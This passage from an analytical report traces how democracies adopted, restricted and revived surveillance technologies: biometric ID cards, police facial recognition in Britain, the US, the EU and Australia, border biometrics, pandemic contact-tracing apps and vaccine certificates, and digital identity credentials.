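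The regulation provides no legal basis for a central database. Issuing offices must delete their copies of the prints within 90 days unless EU or national law requires them to keep the data, so a country can still create a file like the French one. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, introduced a card with a fingerprint chip on 2 November 2026, partly to make travel in the EU easier, according to Blick's *La Suisse lance sa nouvelle carte d'identité biométrique avec puce ce lundi* (2026). Cards could store fingerprints on a chip by 2001. The EU mandated such cards in 2019, and member states had to issue them from 2021, a lag of 20 years. The court annulled the mandate in 2024 but left it in force, and governments renewed it in 2025.

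### How long the court blocks lasted

| Ruling | What came back | Time until it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1998 | A common card format in 2005, then a full system under a 2018 law | 7 years, then 20 |
| Taiwan, 2005 | No fingerprints | 21 years so far |
| France, 2012 | A similar file, not searchable by fingerprint | Under 5 years |
| India, 2018 (private companies only) | Use with the customer's consent | 5 months |
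| Jamaica, 2019 | Voluntary registration | About 2 years |
| European Union, 2024 | The same requirement | No interruption |

Government preferences explain these intervals better than the strength of the rulings does. Taiwan's judges left room for a new fingerprint law, but the cabinet had wanted to drop the old one even before the ruling. The French and Jamaican governments still wanted their systems and changed the features the judges had objected to most.

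Courts also seem to have been more likely to strike down systems that had not yet started. Judges did so in the Philippines, Taiwan, France and Jamaica, while the highest courts of India, Japan and South Korea, and the EU's court, largely upheld systems that were already running. An exception was Mauritius, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 against storing fingerprints centrally after most adults had already given theirs. The government destroyed the database but kept the cards.

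## Facial recognition by police, 1998–2026

Police can use facial recognition without asking anyone to enrol, because governments already hold photographs of most adults from passports, driving licences and arrests. British police now scan millions of faces a year in the street under their general powers. In the United States, about twenty local governments and several states banned or restricted police use from 2019, but some soon eased or reversed these rules. The European Union prohibited most live scanning by police in 2025 but let member states pass laws allowing exceptions.

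### Verification, photo search and live scanning

Facial recognition software reduces a face to a template, as fingerprint systems do with a print, and scores how similar two templates are. The risk to the public depends on whose faces police compare and what they do with the score.

Verification compares one face with one photograph. At a passport gate, a camera checks the traveller against the picture stored in the passport, and the gate opens if the similarity score passes a set threshold. Australia opened such gates to passengers in 2007, and Britain began trying them in 2008.

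In a photo search, police compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera, with every photograph in a database. The software returns a list of candidates, say the 50 most similar, and an officer looks through them. As Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) point out in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, there is usually no guarantee that the suspect is in the database. If not, the software can still return 50 lookalikes.

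Live recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In London the software immediately deletes the template of anyone who doesn't match, and officers see that person's face blurred. Police there normally delete the watchlist within a day and the footage within 31 days, according to the High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

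### When the software began to work

In October 1998 the London borough of Newham connected facial recognition software to its street cameras. By 2002 the system had led to no arrests. In January 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, scanned about 100,000 people arriving at the Super Bowl. The software flagged 19 of them, and police arrested nobody. Tampa then installed similar software in a nightlife district, but abandoned it in 2003 without finding any wanted people.

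The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested the industry's software repeatedly since then. Live Science's *Feds* reported that verification improved between the 2002 and 2006 tests, and NIST (2018) reported failure rates for database searches.

| Test | Task | Failure rate of the best software |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Verifying one person | 20% |
| 2006 | Verifying one person | 1% |
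| 2010 | Searching a database | 5% |
| 2014 | Searching a database | 4% |
| 2018 | Searching a database | 0.2% |

The sudden gain in accuracy after 2014 came from convolutional neural networks, which learn to tell faces apart by training on many photographs. In 2018, about 25 developers had programs that were more accurate than the best software of 2014. In 2019, according to NIST, a few programs could match a side view to a frontal photograph about as well as the best software of 2010 could match two frontal photographs.

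Street cameras perform worse than these figures suggest. The 2018 result came from good-quality police portraits, not video, and measured only whether the right person came top of the list. A live system also needs a threshold for raising an alert. When Grother and colleagues allowed only one false match per 1,000 searches, even the strongest programs missed between 10 and 16 per cent of people in a database of 12 million. That false match rate would still be far too high for a street, where it would produce 3,000 false alerts for every 3 million passers-by.

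With a stricter match setting, police stop fewer strangers but miss more suspects. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested Essex Police's software and found that it recognised 89 per cent of the people on a watchlist of 18,000 images, with about one false match per 5,700 faces. In a separate evaluation at a threshold of 55, Cambridge University researchers found that false matches were extremely rare but the software recognised just over half the people on the list. Since resuming live scanning in 2026, Essex has scanned some 353,000 faces and made 57 arrests with no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate, that many faces would have produced about 60 false matches, so the force is probably using a strict setting and missing many of the people it wants.

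The time police took to adopt live facial recognition depends heavily on when the technology is considered to have become feasible. It was first put to real use in Newham in 1998, but that system never found anyone. South Wales Police made Britain's first arrest from a live alert in May 2017, which makes 2017 the better date. London's police took 22 years to adopt live recognition counting from 1998, but only three counting from 2017. Photo search worked much earlier because an officer could check a list of possible matches. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, started building its photo search system in 2001.

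### Britain's trials and the Bridges case

Leicestershire Police scanned the crowd at a rock festival in 2015, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. The early results were poor. When Cardiff hosted the Champions League final in June 2017, the software raised 2,470 alerts, and 2,297 of them were wrong.

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after the force used facial recognition near him twice, once while he was Christmas shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds. The force's rules did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could place the cameras, and so left too much to individual officers. The force had also failed to assess the privacy risks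 properly or to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges did not object to live recognition itself. They relied heavily on the instant deletion of faces that didn't match, and considered the effect on a passer-by such as Bridges negligible. They added that this effect did not carry more weight because police scanned many other people too, so by that reasoning police could scan far more people without making the practice harder to justify.

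South Wales Police rewrote its policies and later resumed scanning. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports that the force made 93 arrests from more than 150 deployments, at a cost of £3.5 million since 2017. That is about £38,000 per arrest, though the force spent almost a third of the money in the first year.

### From hundreds of deployments to fixed cameras

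The Met made live recognition a regular operation in January 2020, but most of the growth came later. Ten forces in England and Wales scanned 13.3 million faces in 613 deployments between 2015 and September 2025, according to an analysis by the consultancy Leapwise, and 463 of those deployments took place in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that in 2025 the Met alone scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, or about one arrest per 3,500 faces.

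The Met counted 10 false alerts from over three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. Eight of them concerned Black people, an imbalance the force called statistically insignificant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether that is right depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, but if the share matched London's population, about one in seven, this would almost never happen. The imbalance could also arise from unbiased software if Black people were overrepresented on the watchlists, since a Black passer-by would then be compared with more similar faces.

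In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police began a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts at either end of the high street. Previously, officers had to bring the equipment in a van. Officers switched on the fixed cameras only during operations, while colleagues waited nearby. According to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, 24 operations led to 173 arrests, and more than 470,000 people passed the cameras with one false alert. Those arrested included a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been at large for over 20 years after an assault case.

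The force also said that crime in the area had fallen by 10.5 per cent from the same months a year earlier. That shows little about the cameras' effect without figures for similar streets without them. The arrests are better evidence, although officers might have found some of those people anyway.

The Met kept the Croydon cameras and plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (SC Media, 2026, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*). Other forces are starting to use vans or portable cameras. Cambridgeshire police scanned 56,000 faces during their first operations, in Peterborough (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). Eight campaign groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to stop its planned roll-out in August (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*).

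Police have been able to search arrest photographs nationally since 2014, but these searches have attracted less attention than the vans. Many of the photographs show people who were not convicted, because the 2012 act that purged DNA profiles did not cover photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the national search software. At a low threshold, the software wrongly returned a match in 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. Police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then lowered it after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The Home Office says that new software without this bias will be available in 2027.

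### The 2026 judgment and the promised law

In February 2024 a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, whom police wanted. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He was not arrested, so his case is consistent with the Met's statement that no false alert has ever led to an arrest, but that statement does not cover stops like his.

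Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. The Met paid Thompson a settlement and issued a new policy in September 2024, which Thompson and Carlo also challenged. The policy allows officers to scan at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will appear. To find crime hotspots, analysts divide London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command.

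That rule selects hexagons by rank, so about a quarter of those in every command always qualify, however little crime there is. The share could approach half if the places with the most crime were not also those where it was rising fastest. The claimants argued that police could in practice choose almost any busy area. The judges replied on 21 April 2026 that the number of pedestrians was not a criterion and that many busy places did not qualify. They dismissed the claim because rules on purpose, watchlists, places and senior approval now limited officers' scope for arbitrary decisions (High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026)).

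The claimants had not argued that the scanning was disproportionate, so the court did not rule on that. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras such as Croydon's, or a link to ordinary street cameras, which they regarded as speculation. On the day of the judgment, the claimants planned to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*).

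The government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would legislate to require police use to be proportionate and intelligence-led. A single watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. Ministers would also write a binding code of practice, and another for shops and other businesses (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The same announcement mentioned £11 million to triple the number of live recognition vans, so the government is expanding the practice before Parliament has voted on it.

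One promised rule would let officers scan only where they believe wanted people could be present. Bridges' lawyers had asked in 2019 for a stricter rule requiring a reasonable suspicion or real probability, but neither court thought it necessary. The new rule's effect will depend heavily on what counts as belief, because in a city of nine million people a wanted person could be almost anywhere. William Webster, the official who oversees police biometrics in England and Wales, welcomed the plan but listed seven unanswered questions, including how the law would measure necessity and whether the watchdog would have enough money (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). By 17 November the government had not laid the bill before Parliament.

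Live facial recognition was feasible in 2017, and London's police were using it routinely in 2020, three years later. A court restricted its use in South Wales in 2020, but the police there revived it under new rules. No law had specifically authorised it anywhere in Britain by November 2026.

### Scotland

The planned law will not cover Scotland, where policing is a devolved matter. Police Scotland had included live recognition in its ten-year strategy, but dropped it in 2020 after a committee of the Scottish Parliament found no justification for investing in it. The force resumed work on it in September 2025, after a public consultation.

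Scottish ministers say the choice is an operational matter for the police, who must follow data protection law and a statutory code on biometrics. Webster agrees that nothing prevents the force from buying the equipment, but thinks this leaves Scotland in a "perilous position" because police would decide what counts as necessary (O'Sullivan 2026, *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*). Police Scotland also wants to test software in Aberdeen that searches recorded footage for objects. The software can recognise faces, but the proposal excludes that function.

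English police started using live facial recognition without a specific law and are now getting one. Scottish police also have no specific law, but they had not used the technology by November 2026. It was feasible in 2017, and Police Scotland proposed using it, shelved the plan in 2020 and revived it in 2025.

### American bans and their repeal

By 2016 American police could search photographs of more than 117 million adults, about half the adult population, and most of those photographs had been taken for driving licences (Roberts (2016), in *Here's How Many Adult Faces Are Scanned From Facial Recognition Databases*). The Georgetown University researchers who produced that figure also estimated that one in four police departments could run such searches, either on their own or through another agency. Hardly any state legislature had voted on the practice.

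In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and others followed, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses that serve the public. In 2020, Vermont barred its police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, and later made an exception for crimes against children. Maine and Massachusetts allowed searches under certain conditions. By the end of 2024, fifteen states had some limit on police use.

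Two of the strictest rules were relaxed within two years, though police did not regain every use they had before. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but murders rose sharply, and in July 2022 the council allowed police to request photo searches in investigations of violent crime. From July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using the technology unless the legislature passed a law to authorise it. The legislature did so in 2022, on condition that the software scored at least 98 per cent in NIST's tests and that police did not use it to track people live.

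New Orleans police also used live facial recognition, although the city's rules did not allow it. Project NOLA, a private camera network, scanned passers-by for wanted people and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025, while the Washington Post was investigating them. San Francisco's police got around their city's ban on a smaller scale by asking neighbouring forces to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match.

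Searching photos by face was feasible in 2001 and available to about a quarter of American police departments by 2016, a lag of at most 15 years. San Francisco blocked it in 2019, New Orleans in 2020 and Virginia in 2021. New Orleans and Virginia allowed it again in 2022, while San Francisco, Boston and Portland still had their bans in 2025. Local bans appear to last longer where police had not come to rely on the technology and where crime was not the dominant issue when the council reconsidered, but two reversals are too few to confirm this.

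### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. A facial recognition search had matched an old licence photograph of Williams with a blurred image from the shop. Police held him for 30 hours before it became clear that they had the wrong man. Detroit paid $300,000 to settle the case in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a search alone. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

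More accurate software does not remove the main cause of these errors, which is that a search returns the people who look most like the culprit even when he is not in the database. A larger database contains closer lookalikes. If detectives then show a witness the lookalike's picture, the witness may well pick it, and police may treat this as independent confirmation. In Detroit, the security contractor who picked out Williams had not seen the theft, only the video. NIST also found in 2019 that some programs falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones.

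Eight cases are few compared with the number of searches, but the true total is probably higher because police often do not tell defendants that a search led to them. People who plead guilty may never find out.

### Immigration agents' phones

In 2025 the immigration agency ICE gave its agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs a person in the street, and the app compares the face with some 200 million images, including those taken of travellers at the border. People cannot refuse the scan, and the government may keep the pictures for 15 years, including those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026, saying that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

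The app makes photo search closer to a live check, because agents get the result while the person is still there. It also removes the step in which a detective reviews a list of candidates. According to Representative Bennie Thompson, ICE officials told Congress that agents could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. Using border photos this way is an example of function creep, since travellers gave them to enter the country. City and state bans do not bind federal agents, so people in San Francisco can face a scan that their own police are not allowed to perform. Street checks by immigration agents were feasible by 2025 at the latest and in use that year under an agency decision, without a specific law mandating them.

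### The European Union's limits

The EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places since 2 February 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to search for suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

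Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing the use. A judge or independent authority must approve each operation, although in an emergency police may start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. British forces, by contrast, began scanning before they wrote the rules. Many of the arrests in Croydon would have been impossible under the act, because 37 of the 173 were for breaching court conditions, which is not on its list of serious crimes.

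The exceptions are still broad enough to permit regular use. A large city always has some missing people and suspects wanted for serious crimes, so a determined government could justify frequent operations if judges approved them. The AI Act also treats searches of recorded footage much more leniently. Police need approval within 48 hours when they look for a particular suspect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

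Few governments have used the option of live recognition. The German state of Hesse passed a police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 Frankfurt's police began using live recognition around the main railway station to look for missing people, trafficking victims and people who posed a terrorist threat. Each search needs a judge's order. Sweden's government drafted a law in 2025 to let its police use the technology. Hungary extended facial recognition to minor offences in spring 2025, including attendance at a banned Pride march, but V-Dem rated the country an electoral autocracy, so this does not count as adoption by a democracy.

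Germany had already rejected a wider plan. In 2017 and 2018 federal police tested live recognition on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station, and the interior ministry then drafted a bill to allow it at 135 stations. The minister, Horst Seehofer, removed the provision in January 2020 after objections within the coalition. Live recognition at German stations was revived in one city in 2025, eight years after it became feasible.

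### Australia's face-matching bill

In October 2017 Australia's federal and state leaders agreed to share driving licence photographs so that agencies could search nearly every adult's face. In 2018 the government introduced a bill to authorise the system, and it did so again in July 2019 after an election. The bill would have let agencies verify people's identities and search the photographs to identify unknown people, and would have left many safeguards to later agreements.

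In October 2019 the parliamentary committee on intelligence and security, on which the government had a majority, unanimously asked ministers to redraft the bill. It wanted the law itself to set the limits and to protect privacy better. Members of the governing party usually support security bills, so their objection was hard for ministers to ignore. Ministers never brought back a new version, and the bill lapsed before the 2022 election.

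In the months after the committee's report, Australian federal police officers tried Clearview AI, an American service that had collected billions of pictures from the internet. The privacy commissioner ruled in 2021 that they had broken privacy law. Government agencies went on using the verification part of the system without a specific law authorising it. In December 2023 a new government passed an act that authorised verification and prohibited searches to identify unknown people, except to protect people with secret identities, such as undercover officers.

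A national photo search that would help police identify strangers was feasible in 2001, proposed in 2017 and blocked in 2019. In 2023 Parliament approved a narrower system that helps people prove who they are, but not the police search.

### Biometric checks at borders

Governments took longer to start at borders than British police did without a law, even though they had clear laws, public support and travellers who could not vote. In 1996 Congress ordered a system to record when foreigners entered and left the United States, and after the attacks of 2001 it required biometrics. Officers began taking fingerprints and photographs on arrival in January 2004. Recording departures was harder because American airports have no passport control on the way out, so there was no desk for taking fingerprints, and airlines refused to take them.

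Facial recognition offered a cheaper way to record departures. A camera at the boarding gate compares each passenger with stored photographs of the people booked on that flight. Searching a few hundred faces instead of millions makes errors much rarer. Officials tested this in Atlanta in 2016 and extended it airport by airport. A rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 lets them photograph all foreigners who leave, and the government expected to need another three to five years to cover every airport and seaport. American citizens may ask for a manual check instead. Biometric recording of departures was feasible by 2004, when biometric recording of arrivals began, and a law required it that year, but it was still incomplete 21 years later.

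The EU's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps for visitors from outside the union with a file containing a facial image and four fingerprints. The European Commission first proposed it in 2013, withdrew that version and submitted a new one in 2016. The law passed in November 2017, and ministers planned to start in 2020. Governments repeatedly postponed the start because contractors were late with the central computer system and several countries had not installed equipment at their airports and ports. Border officers began using the system in stages on 12 October 2025, with full operation set for 10 April 2026. The system was feasible by 2004 but began operating 21 years later, eight years after the law passed.

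## Phone tracking and vaccine certificates in the pandemic, 2020–2023

In March 2020 Singapore launched the first Bluetooth contact-tracing app, Israel's security service began tracking the phones of infected people, and South Korea linked phone and bank card records in a single tracing system. By July 2021, 19 European countries were exchanging data between their apps. No other technology in this history spread through so many democracies so quickly. Most of the systems had ended by 2023, but some of the laws and technical standards behind them remain.

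### Matching contacts on a server or on the phone

Human contact tracers ask infected people whom they have met, so they miss strangers who were nearby, such as on a bus. Contact-tracing apps were meant to detect those contacts too. Each phone broadcasts a random code by Bluetooth, changes it every few minutes, and stores the codes it receives from nearby phones.

Contact-tracing apps had two main designs. In the central design, the phone of someone who tests positive uploads the codes it has received from nearby phones, and a server matches each code to a phone and warns the owner. In the other design, the phone uploads only the codes it has sent, and every other phone downloads that list and checks it against the codes it has received. If an infected person has been near 50 other users, the server in the central design receives a record of 50 meetings, while the server in the other design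 receives none. Health officials wanted the central data to see how the virus was spreading, but the same data could show a government who had met whom.

Apple and Google largely settled whether tracing apps would match contacts on a central server or on users' phones. iPhones normally restrict apps from using Bluetooth in the background, so a tracing app worked badly once the screen was locked. On 10 April 2020 the two companies announced a system built into their phones that let tracing apps work in the background. It matched contacts on the phone, and apps that used it could not collect location data.

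A central contact-tracing app was feasible in Britain in March 2020, and the government tried one on the Isle of Wight that May. According to PoliticsHome's *NHS coronavirus app to be scrapped*, it detected contacts on 4 per cent of iPhones and 75 per cent of Android phones, compared with 99 per cent for Apple and Google's technology. Ministers dropped the central app for the companies' system on 18 June, although that system could not yet estimate distance in the way required, according to the UK government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*. The replacement app ran from September 2020 to April 2023. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to it because the update would have collected location data (MacRumors' *Apple Blocks Update to UK NHS Contact Tracing App* (2021)).

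France kept the centralized design of its contact-tracing app and launched it in June 2020 without background Bluetooth on iPhones. About 1.9 million people installed the app in its first three weeks, and it warned 14 of them. The design also kept France out of the European system for exchanging warnings between countries.

Massé, Reich and Simon, in *One year under COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, found no reports that European governments had used the apps for mass surveillance. They credited this partly to Apple and Google's privacy rules, but objected that governments had little choice but to accept those rules and that nobody could fully audit the system. *Blind-sided by privacy?* argues that the two companies were in effect making global health policy. They controlled what an app could do on a phone, but not the location records that phone networks hold.

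Contact-tracing apps were feasible in March 2020, and 22 European health authorities later launched them. Low uptake made the apps less useful. In early 2021 the download rate was 49 per cent in Ireland and 30 per cent in Germany, but below 20 per cent in most EU countries. An app registers a meeting only if both people have it, so if users and non-users mix at random, 20 per cent uptake covers 4 per cent of meetings. The last countries left the exchange system by February 2023.

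### Norway's first app

Norway's Smittestopp app, launched in April 2020, stored users' GPS locations and Bluetooth contacts centrally. Users could not agree to contact tracing without also letting the public health institute use their data for research. The app collected data nationwide but sent warnings only in three test municipalities.

In June the data protection authority announced that it intended to ban the app's data processing. It argued that the benefits no longer justified the intrusion, because only about 14 per cent of people aged 16 or over used the app and infections had fallen so low that nobody could tell whether it warned the right people (European Data Protection Board, *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app*, 2020). Because both people need the app for it to record a meeting, 14 per cent uptake would cover about 2 per cent of meetings. The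 Norwegian Institute of Public Health stopped collecting data and erased what it had, but its director warned that this would leave Norway less prepared (*NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp*).

Norway's app was feasible in March 2020 and in operation in April. The health institute ended it in June and on 21 December launched a less intrusive one that did not track location.

### Israel's security service

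In March 2020, Israel began tracing contacts with a phone-tracking system that Shin Bet, its domestic security service, already had for preventing terrorism, so people did not need to install anything. Shin Bet compared the locations of infected people with those of other phones nearby, and the people it identified as contacts received text messages. Justice Isaac Amit later wrote that no other Western democracy had enlisted its secret service against the virus (WUNC (2021)).

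Israel's government first authorised the tracking by emergency regulations. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking could continue beyond the end of that month only under legislation (INCLO's *Israel*). Parliament passed a six-month law in July and extended it the following January. Each government authorisation ran for at most 21 days and needed a parliamentary committee's approval, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva.

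On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court, by six votes to one, left the law standing but restricted its use. The judges feared that a temporary emergency measure was slowly becoming permanent (Calcalist, *Israel's Supreme Court curbs use of phone tracking for Covid-19 carriers*, 2021). From mid-March Shin Bet could trace only infected people who refused to cooperate with health officials. Parliament then ended the tracking (Ravia and Hammer, *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking*, 2021).

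Israel's phone tracking was feasible, mandated and in operation in March 2020. Parliament ended it in March 2021. In late November 2021 ministers again used emergency regulations, this time to track carriers of the new Omicron variant, and let the regulations lapse within a week.

### South Korea's standing powers

South Korea passed its tracing law in 2015, after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. The law let officials collect infected people's location, medical and card payment records without consent. The head of the disease control agency, mayors and provincial governors are among those who can request data when they consider it necessary to stop an infection spreading (Kim 2024, *Contact Tracing in South Korea*).

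On 26 March 2020 the government automated these requests with a system adapted from a "smart city" project. The system linked 28 institutions, including three phone companies and 22 card companies, according to GISWatch. Investigators could reconstruct an infected person's movements almost immediately, and nobody could opt out. Local governments also published the routes of infected people.

After an outbreak in the nightclubs of Itaewon, a district of Seoul, in May 2020, officials collected the names, phone numbers and addresses of about 10,000 people whose phones had been in the area for more than 30 minutes. One of them complained to the Constitutional Court, which rejected the case on 25 April 2024, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Social Sciences, a Hungarian research institute. Korea mandated its tracking system in 2015, and it was in operation in March 2020. The powers remain in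 law.

### Police access to tracing records

Singapore's government had told people that it would use data from its app, TraceTogether, only to trace infections. In January 2021 ministers admitted that police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal procedure law. Police had done so once, for a murder in May 2020 (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). In February parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and drug offences, and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for officials who broke the rules (South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*). The count excludes this case because V-Dem classed Singapore as an electoral autocracy.

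Similar function creep happened in democracies. Police in Western Australia used records from the state's venue check-in app in a murder investigation, and the state parliament banned the practice in June 2021. Later that year police in Mainz, Germany, obtained customers' details from a private check-in app, although the law forbade it. In all three places officials held records that detectives could request. Systems that match contacts on the phone do not create such a store of records.

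### Vaccine certificates

A vaccine certificate was a QR code containing the holder's name, date of birth and proof of vaccination, digitally signed by the issuing authority. A doorman using the official app could check the signature against a list of trusted issuers and admit the holder without contacting a central database or recording the visit.

Israel introduced a certificate for gyms, theatres and similar places in February 2021. The European Commission proposed one for travel on 17 March, and it came into operation across the EU on 1 July, three and a half months later. According to the Commission, more than 2.3 billion certificates were issued. The EU regulation did not require anyone to hold a certificate, and it let governments decide whether to require them within their own countries. All 25 member states that answered a survey in November 2022 had used them domestically, most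 often for events, restaurants and cultural venues.

France quickly widened the use of its Covid certificate. The certificate was feasible in February 2021, and in April President Macron said that people would not need it for everyday places. In June France mandated it and put it into operation for gatherings of more than 1,000 people, and from 9 August people also needed it for cafés, restaurants and long-distance trains. In January 2022 parliament replaced it in most places with a pass for which a negative test was no longer enough. The government suspended that pass on 14 March, but hospitals and care homes kept asking for proof until August, when the certificate ended.

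Italy went further and made certificates a condition of work. From 15 October 2021, all public and private employees had to show proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test. Those without proof lost their pay and risked a fine of €600 to €1,500 if they entered a workplace. Most of the rules ended in spring 2022. Italy's domestic certificate was feasible in February 2021, and it was mandated and in operation that August. Its last use, for visits to hospital wards and care homes, ended in December 2022.

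Governments elsewhere scaled back certificate requirements at about the same time. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) gives the number of member states that still required certificates.

| Month in 2022 | For travel within the EU | For domestic purposes |
|---|---|---|
| March | 17 | 18 |
| May | 7 | 9 |
| August | 0 | 5 |

The EU certificate was feasible in February 2021, mandated that June and in operation in July. Its regulation was due to expire after 12 months. The EU extended it for another year two days before that date, according to The Brussels Times, then let it lapse on 30 June 2023.

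### What governments kept

Norway erased its first app's data, and the EU retired the exchange system for tracing apps but kept a procedure for reactivating it (European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps*). The certificate system continued after its regulation expired. The next day, 1 July 2023, the World Health Organization took over the technical framework for a voluntary network that now connects more than 80 countries. The European Commission's *International Cooperation* lists planned uses that include digital versions of the yellow fever booklet and a European vaccination card, and it gives entering a new job or school as an example of when people might show proof of vaccination.

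The network shares only the keys for checking signatures, so it holds no medical records. A government that wanted to require health certificates again would need a legal basis, but it would no longer have to design the technology or persuade other countries to recognise it.

### Speed compared with earlier systems

| System | From feasible to deployed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's first tracing app | 1 month | 2 months |
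| Israel's phone tracking | Under 1 month | 12 months, with breaks |
| France's certificates | 4 months | 14 months |
| EU certificate | 5 months | 24 months |
| American bulk call records | 9 years | 14 years |
| British DNA database | 9 years | 31 years so far |
| British number-plate network | 27 years | 20 years so far |

The lags are short partly because of the starting date used to measure them. The tools were new combinations of existing technology, such as Shin Bet's tracking system, Korea's data hub and smartphones. Governments could search phone records on a large scale by 1992, and counting from then gives Israel a lag of 28 years. The emergency shortened the time between deciding to use a tool on everyone and doing so.

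### Whether expiry dates made the difference

An expiry date means that supporters of a power need a majority to keep it, rather than opponents needing one to end it. Israel's authorisations expired after 21 days, so ministers had to make their case again for each renewal.

Most phone tracking and vaccine certificate systems ended before their legal deadlines or for reasons unrelated to them. A regulator stopped Norway's app, and in Israel a court ruled before parliament made its decision. EU countries had dropped every travel requirement ten months before the EU certificate regulation expired, and France suspended its vaccine pass four and a half months early. South Korea, whose tracing law had no end date, stopped QR check-ins at restaurants and other venues in February 2022, as European governments were lifting their own rules. The lack of an expiry date had more effect on whether a power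 stayed in law than on how long officials used it.

Expiry dates have also failed to end surveillance that agencies still wanted. Congress repeatedly renewed Section 702, the American foreign-intelligence power, and collection continued after the law lapsed in 2026. Britain kept its wartime identity card after the war because departments had found other uses for it. By contrast, the pandemic tools belonged mainly to health ministries, which had little use for them once most people had been vaccinated or infected. Certificates also inconvenienced nearly every voter, whereas police databases mostly affect people with little political influence.

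These explanations are hard to separate because all the cases come from one emergency that ended everywhere at about the same time. Expired measures can also return quickly. Israel took only days to resume tracking in November 2021 because Shin Bet had kept its system for counter-terrorism.

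## Digital identity and online age checks, 2017–2026

Vaccine certificates put a signed document on people's phones that a stranger could check in seconds. Governments have since tried to do the same with general proof of identity, but voters have been wary. Swiss voters approved a digital identity in 2025 by less than a percentage point, and Britain dropped its digital identity scheme in July 2026. Online age checks have met less resistance, although they require adults to prove their age. They spread from one American state in January 2023 to half the states by the end of 2025.

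### How a phone proves a single fact

A government department signs a digital credential much as health authorities signed vaccine certificates. The holder keeps it in a phone app called a wallet and presents it to a shop or employer. The National Audit Office warns that a checker may not spot a fake by looking at the screen, so the checker needs a scanner or an app.

To let people show one fact at a time, the government signs a list of codes instead of the facts themselves. Software combines each fact, such as the name, the birth date or the statement "over 18", with a random number and turns the result into a code that nobody can convert back. At the till, the phone sends the signed list, the statement "over 18" and its random number. The scanner repeats the calculation and looks for the result on the list. A match shows that the government vouched for the statement, but the shop can't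 read the other entries. Without the random numbers, a computer could quickly convert every plausible birth date into a code and see which one appeared on the list.

Two shops that received the same signed list could still work out that they had served the same customer. Issuers can prevent this by giving each phone a batch of single-use credentials. Britain's design would also have sent the checker a photograph, so staff could confirm they had the right person.

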